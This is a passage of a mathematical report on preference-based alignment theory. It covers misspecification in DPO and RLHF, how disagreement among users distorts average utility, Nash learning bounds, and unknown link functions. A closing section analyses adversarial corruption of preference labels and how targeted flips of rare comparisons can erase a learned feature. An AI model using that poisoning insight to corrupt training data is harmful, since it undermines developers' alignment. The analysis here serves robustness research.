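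A more flexible policy class removes DPO's misspecification only if some reward function describes the annotators' preferences. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves an upper bound on the lowest attainable excess log-loss, with one term for the limits of the policy class and another, called triangle-curl, for preferences among three responses that no set of scores can reproduce. Under additional boundedness assumptions, the paper also proves a lower bound proportional to the triangle-curl term, so even an arbitrarily large policy would not eliminate that part of the error.

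## What if no single Bradley–Terry reward describes the people?

When preferences contain cycles, no reward fits the win rates, and an analyst with enough data can detect the misfit. But when people disagree with each other, one reward may fit every win rate exactly and still rank the responses wrongly for the population as a whole, and the analyst could not detect this error from the win rates.

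### A perfect fit to the wrong target

Suppose that each user i has a utility u_i between 0 and 1 for every response, and prefers y to y' with probability

σ(b·(u_i(y) − u_i(y'))).

All users have the same choice sharpness b. A user picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 with probability σ(b), which is 73% at b = 1 and 99.995% at b = 10. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) analyses this model and writes β for b, but in this report β is the KL strength.

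Let b = 10. Suppose 60% of users prefer a short answer to a long one by 0.3, and the other 40% prefer the long answer by 1. The short answer wins

0.6·σ(3) + 0.4·σ(−10) ≈ 57%

of the comparisons, but its average utility is lower by 0.4·1 − 0.6·0.3 = 0.22. A preference of 0.3 already settles 95% of a user's choices. The other group's preference is more than three times as strong, but it can raise that figure only to 100%.

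Maximum likelihood gives the short answer a reward lead of 0.29, which reproduces the 57% exactly, so better response features can't improve the fit. Changing β doesn't help either. If π_ref produces the two answers equally often, the trained policy gives the short one 57% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 0.1. Lowering β reduces average utility further, and the best β is infinite, which is equivalent to no training.

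More comparisons wouldn't help either if each user supplies only one. The short answer would also win 57% of the time if every user preferred it by 0.029, and in that case it would be the better answer. The two populations produce identical data but need opposite policies.

However, information about the user can raise average utility. If each user's less preferred answer is worth 0, always giving the long answer yields an average utility of 0.40, while giving each group its favourite answer yields 0.58. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) studies policies that depend on the user's group.

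The mistake does not hurt everyone. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) quantifies this for linear utilities. A user's loss is the inner product of that user's weights and the difference in average features between the best policy and the learned one, and it is negative for some users. In the example, moving from the long answer to the short one raises utility by 0.3 for 60% of users and lowers it by 1 for the rest.

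This counts as a mistake only if average utility is the goal. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends that goal with a theorem Harsanyi proved in 1955. Under the theorem, social welfare must be the sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk, society treats individuals symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. However, Harsanyi's utilities describe choices between gambles, and *The Sign Estimator* acknowledges that its own describe choices between definite outcomes.

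Assuming the same b for everyone also matters, because more consistent choices then imply stronger preferences. Suppose instead that the 40% prefer the long answer by only 0.3 but choose more carefully, with a sharpness of 33. The data would be the same, but the short answer would have the higher average utility.

### How much disagreement the earlier bounds tolerate

The bounds for a misspecified linear reward can also cover mild disagreement among users. The following extension is original to this report. Suppose user i has reward b·u_i, and r̄ is the average of these rewards over users. The KL penalty is the same for everyone, so the average of the users' regularized objectives is J with r̄ as the true reward.

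For a given pair of responses, let D be a user's reward difference. The pooled win rate is E[σ(D)], while a single annotator with reward r̄ would have a win rate of σ(E[D]). The second derivative of σ never exceeds 1/(6√3) in absolute value, so a Taylor expansion gives

|E[σ(D)] − σ(E[D])| ≤ Var(D)/(12√3) ≈ 0.048·Var(D).

Now let V be the largest variance of D on any compared pair, and let ε and θ° refer to r̄. The win probability that θ° predicts is then within ε/2 + 0.048·V of the true one, and the repaired lemma becomes

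‖θ† − θ°‖_Σ ≤ (ε/2 + 0.048·V)/γ.

The misspecification floor rises by 0.048·κV/γ. If predicted reward differences are at most 1 and users' reward differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the increase is about 0.06κ. In the example of the short and long answers, V is about 41 and the bound is too large to be informative.

### Maximum likelihood ranks by win rate

With more than two responses, the pooled win rates may not fit any reward, but there is a simple rule for the order of the fitted rewards if each response has its own reward and both responses in a comparison are independent draws from a distribution μ. Setting the gradient of the log-likelihood to zero gives, for every response y,

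Σ μ(y')·σ(r̂(y) − r̂(y')) = Σ μ(y')·P(y beats y'),

where both sums run over the opponents y'. The right side is y's win rate against a random opponent from μ, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. This is the Borda score, after a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often they beat the others. The left side is an increasing function of r̂(y), and the function is the same for every response. A response with a higher Borda score therefore gets a higher fitted reward.

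Gölz and colleagues credit this observation to Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023). It implies that RLHF moves towards the response with the highest Borda score as the KL penalty vanishes. DPO does too, because it fits the same rewards.

The score depends on μ because a response can do well against some opponents and badly against others. If the pairs are not independent draws, different responses are compared against different mixes of opponents, and the rule no longer holds.

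### Distortion without a KL constraint

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss from disagreement by a method's distortion, which is the best average utility any allowed policy can attain divided by the average utility of the learned policy. They take the worst case over populations and assume unlimited comparisons. In the example of the short and long answers, the ratio is 0.40/0.18, or about 2.2. Unlike the suboptimality gap, the ratio depends on where zero is set on the utility scale.

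The main tool is a linear bound on the logistic function. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(b·(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ b·(u/4 − ℓ·v), with ℓ = (σ(b) − 1/2)/b.

The slope of σ at zero is 1/4, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and b. Since the right side is linear, averaging it over users turns a statement about win rates into one about average utilities. The price is the ratio of the two slopes,

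Q = 1/(4ℓ) = (b/2)·(1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)),

which is close to 1 for small b and close to b/2 for large b.

Without a KL constraint, RLHF picks the response ŷ with the highest Borda score. Let y* be the response with the highest average utility, and write U for average utility. The linear bound and its mirror image give

Borda(ŷ) − 1/2 ≤ b·(U(ŷ)/4 − ℓ·U(μ)),

Borda(y*) − 1/2 ≥ b·(ℓ·U(y*) − U(μ)/4).

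Because ŷ has the higher score, U(ŷ)/4 + (1/4 − ℓ)·U(μ) is at least ℓ·U(y*). The average Borda score is 1/2, so ŷ scores at least 1/2. The first line then implies that U(μ) is at most Q·U(ŷ). Together, these bounds give U(y*) ≤ Q²·U(ŷ), so the distortion of RLHF is at most Q², which is of order b².

Gölz and colleagues also construct a population with three kinds of users for which the distortion approaches b for large b. These results don't establish where the true worst case lies between b and b². The table lists values of their formulas.

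| Sharpness b | User picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower bound for any method | Lower bound for RLHF | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.35 | 3.15 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 8.0 | 25 |

Gölz and colleagues consider 4.6 plausible, assuming that users choose their least preferred response over their favourite 1% of the time.

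The lower bound for any method is Q when each user supplies one comparison and there are many responses. To see why, suppose b = 10 and 4.8% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the rest value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.01. Every pair splits 50–50, so the data are fair coin tosses and no method can find the special response except by luck. Yet its average utility is 0.048, five times that of any other response. Brodkey and colleagues show that the bound still holds if the learner chooses the pairs adaptively and sees information about each user, as long as that information is unrelated to the user's preferences.

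If users supply several comparisons each, a method could in principle look for patterns within a user's answers. The bound Q then still applies to methods that rarely choose a response that loses to every other, and RLHF is one of them. (Nash learning, which the next section covers, attains Q exactly.)

RLHF does worse when the two responses in a pair are not independent draws. For any b, Gölz and colleagues construct populations and pair frequencies that make RLHF's distortion arbitrarily large. They raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, but the inverse-probability weights that Chiang and colleagues use should remove the problem there. These weights make all pairs count equally, which is equivalent to drawing both models independently and uniformly and discarding identical pairs. The ranking is therefore again by Borda score, and the upper bound of Q² applies.

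### How an anchor can make it worse

In the alignment version of the problem, the learned policy and the best policy it is compared with must both stay within a given KL divergence of π_ref. Gölz and colleagues prove that any policy that solves the KL-constrained problem also solves the KL-penalized problem for a suitable β, and vice versa for a suitable KL budget. With this constraint added, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in b, even though one might expect the constraint to limit the damage from a wrong reward.

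Their construction has three responses, here called niche, modest and popular. A minority of users, with share 10/(10 + e^b), values only the niche response. The majority values the popular response at 1, the modest one at 1/b and the niche one at 0. For b = 10, the minority is 0.045% of users, and the numbers are as follows.

| Response | Utility to minority | Utility to majority | Average utility | Wins against popular | Fitted reward |
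|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niche | 1 | 0 | 0.00045 | 0.050% | −7.60 |
| Modest | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.035% | −7.96 |
| Popular | 0 | 1 | 0.9995 | – | 0 |

Both the niche and the modest response nearly always lose to the popular one. The majority slightly prefers the modest response to the niche one, but this raises the chance of beating the popular one only from 0.005% to 0.012%. Although the minority is small, it adds more than that to the niche response's win rate.

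In direct comparisons, the modest response beats the niche one 73% of the time. But the popular response is so common under μ that direct comparisons between the other two hardly affect the fit. The fitted rewards in the table are for the limit in which they have no effect. For b = 10, the niche response gets the higher reward of the two once the popular response is about 3,100 times as common as each of them. Gölz and colleagues make it roughly e^b times as common in their proof sketch, which is about 22,000 times. (Their full proof instead includes many copies of the popular response and draws uniformly from all responses.)

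Without a KL constraint this error is harmless, because RLHF chooses the popular response, which is the best. Suppose instead that π_ref almost never produces the popular response and produces the other two equally often, and that the KL budget is log 2. Moving all the probability from two equally likely responses to one of them gives a KL divergence of log 2, so the policy can choose almost freely between niche and modest. It can't make the popular response common, because that would require a much larger divergence. RLHF picks the niche response because the reward model has these two in the wrong order, while the best policy picks the modest one, whose average utility is about 220 times higher. For general b, average utility is about 1/b for the modest response and 10·e^(−b) for the niche one, so the ratio grows exponentially.

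This happens only if the popular response is extremely rare under π_ref. The next table gives an original calculation for b = 10 and a KL budget of log 2.

| Probability of popular under π_ref | Best average utility | Average utility of RLHF | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.128 | 0.101 | 1.3 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.100 | 0.023 | 4.4 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.100 | 0.00046 | 217 |

When the popular response starts with a probability of one in a million, RLHF raises it to nearly 7% within the KL budget, because the fitted reward of that response is almost 8 higher than the others. This increases average utility by more than the wrong ordering of the other two responses reduces it. The proof by Gölz and colleagues uses a much rarer popular response than the table does, with a probability below exp(−2e^b), or about 10^(−19,000) for b = 10.

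The ratio can be exponential even when the loss is small. In the limit of this example, RLHF loses about 0.1 in average utility, and the ratio is large because the learned policy's utility is close to zero. The suboptimality gap is also small relative to the rewards, which range from 0 to 10. It is about 0.95 with r̄ as the true reward, β = 0.1 and the popular response at 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

### The mismatch between comparisons and reference

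The construction depends on a popular response that dominates the comparisons but is almost absent from π_ref. If the comparisons came from π_ref instead, most of them would be between the niche and modest responses. The fitted reward would then put the modest response ahead by 1.0, and RLHF would choose it. Gölz and colleagues noted that their proof relies on this mismatch between the comparison distribution μ and π_ref, and left open how large the distortion can be when the two agree.

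A follow-up paper that shares an author with the first, Haghtalab, largely settles the question. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, presented in 2026, trace the exponential growth to the mismatch and not to RLHF itself. They prove upper and lower bounds for several ranges of the KL strength. In a range they describe as representative, the distortion is of order

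b·B,

up to logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the log density ratio between μ and π_ref. When the two distributions agree, the distortion is of order b. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, since every method has a distortion of at least Q, or about b/2.

The two papers are compatible. In the last table, the log density ratios for the popular response are about 14, 46 and 230, and the distortion is below b·B in every row. b·B can be exponential in b only if B is, and the extremely rare response in the original proof makes B that large.

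The result assumes that every user follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same sharpness. The theorem is for RLHF with reward clipping, so it doesn't cover unclipped rewards. The bound is a worst case over populations, so a large B allows high distortion but doesn't make it likely.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, but for language models the log density ratio adds up over tokens. If a response has 200 tokens and each is twice as likely under μ as under π_ref, the log ratio is about 139. A developer who trains on comparisons between another model's responses could easily have a mismatch of this size. Sampling both responses from π_ref avoids the mismatch.

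Matching the distributions removes the extra factor B, but RLHF still favours the short answer, which wins 57% of its comparisons with the long one whichever distribution the pairs come from. At b = 4.6, there is a population on which any method loses a factor of about 2.35, even with unlimited comparisons.

### A wrong link with a common reward

Misspecification does less harm if everyone shares the reward r*, but y beats y' with probability g(r*(y) − r*(y')) for some increasing function g other than σ. A response with a higher reward then has a higher win rate against every opponent, and so a higher Borda score. If each response has its own fitted reward and the two responses in each pair are drawn independently, maximum likelihood ranks responses by Borda score, which is the correct order. Without a KL penalty, a policy that always picks the top-ranked response is optimal.

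With a KL penalty, the sizes of the rewards matter too, and the same win rates can imply larger or smaller reward differences under a different link function. Gölz and colleagues cite Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), who show that comparisons do not determine the optimal policy if the link function is unknown.

If the link is close to logistic, the repaired lemma limits the error for linear rewards. This is again an original calculation. Let η be the largest difference between g and σ over the true reward differences that occur. The win probabilities that θ° predicts are then within ε/2 + η of the true ones, so

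‖θ† − θ°‖_Σ ≤ (ε/2 + η)/γ.

We can test the bound on the first section's annotator, who clicks at random on one pair in ten. When two responses' rewards differ by 1, the annotator chooses the better one 70.8% of the time instead of the 73.1% that Bradley–Terry predicts, so η = 0.023. Maximum likelihood estimates the difference as 0.885, an error of 0.115, which is within the bound of 0.118.

The error grows with the reward difference because this annotator never prefers a response more than 95% of the time. A true difference of 1 shrinks by 11%, but a true difference of 5 shrinks by 44%, to 2.8, so no single change in β can correct both. The resulting loss is still small. With two responses that are equally likely under π_ref and β = 1, the suboptimality gap is about 0.001 for a true difference of 1 and 0.07 for a difference of 5.

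Some researchers change the training method instead. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose an algorithm meant to tolerate departures from the Bradley–Terry model in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*. They argue that the model's assumptions may not reflect the complexity of real judgements.

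## What can be guaranteed without assuming a true reward model?

An agnostic guarantee does not assume that any member of the learner's class is correct. It ensures that the gap between the learner and the best member of that class vanishes as the data grow. Its usefulness depends on how it measures "best". For linear rewards, the measure could be the likelihood of the observed choices, the true value of the resulting policy, or the policy's chance of beating any rival.

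### Matching the likelihood of the best linear reward

Agnostic guarantees for likelihood are standard. Examples include the earlier bounds by Ostrovskii and Bach and by Chardon and colleagues on the excess log-loss over the best linear reward.

A small excess log-loss does not imply a good policy, even when the excess is zero. The three responses with true rewards (1, 2, 0) and features (1, −1, 0) show this when 99% of comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. The weight with the highest likelihood is 0.95, and a weight of −0.43 has a log-loss that is 0.22 higher per comparison. But with a uniform π_ref, training on −0.43 raises the objective, while training on a weight near 1, such as 0.95, lowers it.

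The problem also arises with a correct model. In the earlier example, a response that π_ref produces once in a million times gets nearly all of the policy's probability at β = 0.1 if its fitted reward is 1.84 higher than the rest. If this response has its own feature and all responses are equally good, the suboptimality gap is 1.36. But the error raises the expected log-loss by only 0.00000075, because so few comparisons include this response. The usual excess log-loss, d/(2n), falls below that level only with more than about 670,000 comparisons per feature.

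### Matching the best policy built from a linear reward

A more useful benchmark is the highest true value J that the Gibbs policy of any linear reward attains. If the learner observes numerical rewards for responses drawn from π_ref, it can meet this benchmark without any assumption about r* except boundedness. It estimates the expected reward of each candidate policy π by importance weighting, as the average of

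(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))·(observed reward),

subtracts the KL penalty, which requires no labels, and picks the candidate with the highest result. If the candidate rewards have range R, the weights are at most exp(R/β). For observed rewards between 0 and 1, a standard concentration argument then bounds the loss relative to the best candidate by order

√(exp(R/β)·d/n),

up to logarithms, once n is well above exp(R/β)·d. There is no misspecification floor relative to this benchmark. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 with d = 10 and R = 1 takes about 2,700 samples at β = 1 and 22 million at β = 0.1.

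The exponential factor is unavoidable in the worst case. In the earlier haystack problem with β = δ/(2·log K), a learner has an expected gap of about δ/2 until its sample size is comparable to K, which equals exp(δ/(2β)). The best linear Gibbs policy, however, loses at most 2ε, which is less than δ/2 when the dimension is large enough.

Optimizing J is a separate difficulty because it is not concave in the weights. In the earlier example with true rewards (1, 1, 0) and β = 0.1, J has two equal maxima and a lower value at the midpoint between them, where DPO stays.

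When the data are comparisons instead of numerical rewards, no learner can meet this benchmark in general, even if all annotators share one reward and follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In the following example, which is original to this report, prompts replace the disagreeing users of the previous section. On 60% of prompts, the short answer's reward is higher by 3. On the other 40%, the long answer's reward is higher by 10. Nothing about a prompt shows which kind it is, and each prompt appears only once in the data. The short answer wins 57% of comparisons, the same share as if its reward were higher by 0.29 on every prompt.

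If π_ref produces both answers equally often and β = 1, the best policy in the first case gives the long answer 90% of the time, and the best policy in the second gives the short answer 57% of the time. Since the data are the same in both cases, any learner loses at least 0.15 in one of them, however many prompts it trains on. Repeated comparisons on each prompt would distinguish them.

The learner can still compete on win rate against π_ref, which comparisons measure directly. Importance weighting estimates this win rate without assuming anything about preferences, using 1 for a win and 0 for a loss as the observed reward. But a policy that beats π_ref can still lose to other policies. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and π_ref nearly always produces A. With a weak KL penalty, the policy with the best win rate against π_ref mostly produces C, which loses to B.

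### The preference game

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, ask instead for a policy that no rival beats once both pay for moving away from π_ref. In their game, which the first section mentioned, a policy π maximizes, and its opponent π' minimizes,

J(π, π') = P(π beats π') − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β·KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

Here P(π beats π') is the probability that an annotator prefers a response from π to one from π'. The KL terms make the equilibrium unique, and by symmetry both players use the same policy π_N, with a value of 1/2. This policy is proportional to

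π_ref(y|x)·exp(P(y beats π_N)/β),

so it is the Gibbs policy of its own win rates. The game gap of a policy π is 1/2 minus its value against the opponent that does best against it. In a 60% cycle with a uniform π_ref, the equilibrium is uniform, and always giving the same response has a game gap of 0.14 at β = 0.1.

Munos and colleagues take P as known and study how to compute the equilibrium. Each step of their algorithm improves the policy against a mixture of itself and π_ref. After t steps, the KL divergence of π_N from the current policy is at most 8/(β²·(t+1)). At β = 0.1, guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.01 takes 80,000 steps.

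When a Bradley–Terry reward exists, the equilibrium π_N generally differs from the optimal policy π* at the same β, because win rates compress large reward differences. If two responses are equally likely under π_ref and their rewards differ by 1, then at β = 0.1 π* produces the better one more than 99.99% of the time and π_N 91% of the time. Under the original objective, π_N's suboptimality gap is 0.06. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* that using the log-odds of winning as the payoff removes this difference, because the game then splits into two separate reward-maximization problems.

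### How many comparisons the game needs

Ye and colleagues gave the first sample bounds for learning the regularized game from data. They assume a finite class of N preference functions that contains the true one. Their method for a fixed dataset keeps every candidate whose predictions are close to those of the maximum likelihood fit, and chooses the policy with the best worst case over these candidates and all opponents. With probability at least 1 − δ, its game gap is at most

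4·√(2C·log(N/δ)/n).

The coverage factor C requires data on the equilibrium policy against every possible opponent. Ye and colleagues doubt this is realistic for language models. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the responses of two models from the same family, Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-2B-it.

Their online method avoids the coverage assumption. In each of T batches, a main policy plays the equilibrium of the fitted preferences, and a second policy seeks opponents about which the data are least informative. To bring the gap of at least one main policy below a, the method needs

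18·T²·log(2TN/δ)/a²

comparisons, where T is about twice the eluder coefficient, a version of the eluder dimension for policies. For T = 20, a = 0.1 and a logarithm of 20, this is about 14 million.

The faster rate of Wu and colleagues improves the dependence on the gap from 1/a² to 1/a. For a fixed dataset, they require

(8/β)·(e^(2/β) + (4/β²)·e^(8/β))·C·log(N/δ)/a

comparisons, where C now measures coverage of π_ref. The constants are very large. At β = 1, with C = 1, log(N/δ) = 20 and a = 0.1, the formula gives 19 million comparisons, against 64,000 for the slower bound of Ye and colleagues with their own C set to 1. The faster bound becomes the smaller of the two only for gaps below about 0.0003.

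Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, also obtain a rate of 1/n by computing the equilibrium of a least-squares fit. They explain that the pessimistic proof reduces the gap to a term linear in the estimation error, which gives only 1/√n. Their proof uses the curvature of the KL penalty to obtain a squared error. They assume coverage of all pairs in which one player uses the equilibrium policy and the other deviates. Earlier work showed that offline learning in such games needs coverage of this kind.

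Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study the closest analogue of a linear reward. They model the probability that y beats y' as

μ(φ(x,y)ᵀ·Θ·φ(x,y')),

where μ is a known link and Θ is an unknown matrix with Θᵀ = −Θ. If the features include a constant, every linear Bradley–Terry reward is a special case. The model also allows cycles. Three responses whose two-dimensional features point in directions 120 degrees apart can beat each other in a circle, each 60% of the time.

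For the logistic link and a KL penalty, their theorem bounds the game gap for any estimator Θ̂ by (1/(8β) + 1/4) times the mean of ‖(Θ̂ − Θ)·φ‖² over the learned policy's responses. If the features are also assumed to cover all directions, the total gap over T online rounds is of order d⁴·(log T)²/(β·C_min), where C_min measures that coverage. The dependence on 1/β is linear rather than exponential.

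### Misspecification returns one level up

All these sample bounds require the class of preference functions to contain the true one. The class can include cyclic preferences, but a model with poor features can still predict the wrong win rates. The next bounds, which are original to this report, cover this misspecified case.

Let P̂ be the fitted preference function, π̂ its equilibrium, and ε_P the largest error in any win probability. Let π̃ be the opponent that does best against π̂ under the true preferences. Since π̂ is an equilibrium under P̂, it scores at least 1/2 against π̃ there, so its game gap X is at most the error in its predicted win rate against π̃. The error in its win rate against itself is zero, because both values are 1/2. Subtracting this zero leaves only the part of the error that comes from the difference between π̃ and π̂, which is at most 2ε_P times their total variation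 distance. As in the reward case, X also equals β·KL(π̂ ‖ π̃), which by Pinsker's inequality is at least 2β times the squared distance. Combining the two gives

X ≤ min{ε_P, 2ε_P²/β}.

At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in win probabilities causes a loss of at most 0.002, and an error of 0.05 causes a loss of at most 0.05. As with rewards, the guarantee is quadratic in the error only while the error is small compared with β.

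Uniform accuracy is a strong requirement, and fitting controls only the average error. Let s be the root-mean-square error of P̂ on pairs drawn independently from π_ref. Both π̂ and π̃ stay within a factor e^(1/β) of π_ref. Using Hellinger distance in place of total variation then leads to

X ≤ (4/β)·e^(2/β)·s².

With unlimited data, s for a least-squares fit is the smallest average error in the class. For s = 0.05 and β = 1, the bound is 0.07. When the class contains the true reward model, s² shrinks like 1/n, so this argument also replaces the e^(8/β) in Wu and colleagues' bound with e^(2/β).

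Some evidence suggests that preference functions fit better than rewards. Ye and colleagues trained a preference model and a reward model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 checkpoint on the same comparisons. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the preference model's accuracy was 94.8% and the reward model's was 87.8%. In the other three categories, the difference was less than two points. The preference model takes both responses as input together, which may make it more accurate on mathematics and code even if the underlying preferences contain no cycles.

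### Winning comparisons and average utility

An equilibrium policy's average utility also has a guarantee when users disagree. In the previous section's model of users with a common sharpness b, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning is exactly Q, which is about b/2 for large b. In the proof for the version with a KL limit, the equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons with the policy that has the highest average utility within the limit. Applying the previous section's linear bound on σ once converts this win rate into a comparison of average utilities, which introduces a single factor of Q.

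The result holds for any distribution of comparison pairs that gives every pair positive probability, and for any KL limit. It therefore avoids the exponential distortion that RLHF can have when the compared responses differ greatly from those of π_ref. With a KL penalty instead of a limit, the result compares the learned policy with policies no further from π_ref than it is. But the theorem requires an estimate of the win rate for every pair of responses. Its finite-sample error grows as the rarest response becomes rarer, and a language model has far too many possible responses to estimate every win rate.

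A distortion of Q also allows a poor choice. In the previous section's example, the short answer wins most comparisons, so without a KL penalty Nash learning's equilibrium policy always gives it, as does the RLHF policy. No rival beats this policy, so its game gap is zero, yet always giving the long answer would more than double average utility.

### Leaving the link unspecified

Another approach keeps a common reward but drops the assumption that choices are logistic. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) lets the probability that y beats y' be any increasing function of r*(x,y) − r*(x,y'), and this link function is unknown. The policy class must contain the target policy π, which has the highest true reward within a fixed KL limit. As in DPO, log(π/π_ref) then equals the reward up to a scale and a per-prompt shift, and the unknown link absorbs the scale.

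The earlier result that comparisons do not determine the optimal policy when the link is unknown applies at a fixed β. Doubling every reward and stretching the link by a factor of two leaves all choice probabilities unchanged, yet it changes the optimal policy unless the KL budget is fixed instead of β. With a fixed budget, the learner can find the right scale from prompts alone, by adjusting β until the policy's KL divergence equals the budget.

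With enough comparisons among three or more responses, we can identify the differences in reward between responses up to a positive constant factor. The reward difference between responses 1 and 3 is the sum of the differences between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3. Any rescaling of the differences must preserve such sums, and the only increasing functions that do so multiply by a positive constant.

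Kallus analyses three estimators. The first fits the best increasing link for each candidate policy and maximizes the likelihood. It converges to the optimal policy, but without a proven rate. The second estimates the link by one-dimensional regression and then treats it as known. For simple policy classes with complexity v, its policy error is of order √(v·log n/n), and error in the link estimate has only a second-order effect if that estimate is smooth enough. The third ranks pairs of responses by their predicted lead. It has the same rate as the second for simple classes but a slower one for rich classes, in one case n^(−1/12) instead of n^(−1/4). The constants depend on the smallest positive probability under π_ref, which is tiny for a language model.

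In simulations with 1,000 comparisons and ten responses per prompt, DPO got worse as the link moved away from logistic, while the regression method did best throughout. A small experiment with a 0.6-billion-parameter language model showed a similar pattern over four runs, but the first two methods were noisy, and a practical version of the ranking method was the most stable of the three.

If the policy class does not contain the target, none of the theorems applies. Kallus expects an error bound with two terms, one for estimation and one for the distance between the target and the policy the method converges to. That distance may be much larger than the smallest possible in the class, because the policy each method converges to depends on how well it fits the preferences, not on how close it is to the target. Leaving the link unspecified therefore removes the distortion from the annotator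 who clicks at random on one pair in ten, but not the errors from missing features.

### When some comparisons are corrupted

Careless annotators or deliberate manipulation may produce some labels that follow no preference model. Kallus cites two methods for training on such labels, by Liang and colleagues and Kong and colleagues (both 2024). For maximum likelihood with a linear reward, the repaired lemma gives a bound, which is again an original calculation.

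Suppose an adversary sees the data and changes the outcomes of a fraction α of the comparisons, but not the responses in them. Let v = θ̂ − θ°. Each changed label alters the inner product of v with the gradient of the log-loss by at most |v·z|/n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these changes add up to at most √α·‖v‖_Σ. The rest of the argument is as before, so with unlimited data

‖θ̂ − θ°‖_Σ ≤ (ε/2 + √α)/γ.

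The misspecification floor rises by κ·√α/γ. If the corruption is independent of the responses in the pair, each win probability changes by at most α, and the floor rises by only κ·α/γ. For α = 1% and reward differences of at most 1, these increases are 0.51κ and 0.05κ.

The square root reflects the damage a targeted attack can do. If only 1% of comparisons are informative about some feature, the adversary can change all of them, and then no method can recover that feature's weight. In the preference game, the same reasoning bounds the game gap of a least-squares fit to a correct class by (16α/β)·e^(2/β). At β = 1, this bound is about 0.12 when one label in a thousand is changed (α = 0.001).

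The table lists the error that can remain with unlimited data.

| Method | Assumption kept | Benchmark | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, linear reward | None about the true reward | Likelihood of the best linear reward | None in likelihood; no bound on policy value |
| Importance weighting, numerical rewards | Bounded rewards; responses from π_ref | Best Gibbs policy of a linear reward | None |
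| Importance weighting, comparisons | Responses from π_ref | Best win rate against π_ref in the class, minus KL penalty | None |
| Preference game (Ye, Wu, Zhang and their colleagues) | Class contains the true preferences; coverage or exploration | Equilibrium | None |
| Preference game, wrong class | Fitted win probabilities within ε_P | Equilibrium | min{ε_P, 2ε_P²/β} |
| Nash learning with all win rates (Gölz and colleagues) | Bradley–Terry users with equal sharpness | Highest average utility within the KL limit | A factor of up to Q |
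| Unspecified link (Kallus) | Common reward; policy class contains the target | Best policy within the KL budget | None; no theorem if the class is wrong |
| Maximum likelihood, fraction α corrupted | Bradley–Terry before corruption; reward linear to within ε | Optimal policy π* | (2 + κ/(2γ))·ε + κ·√α/γ |
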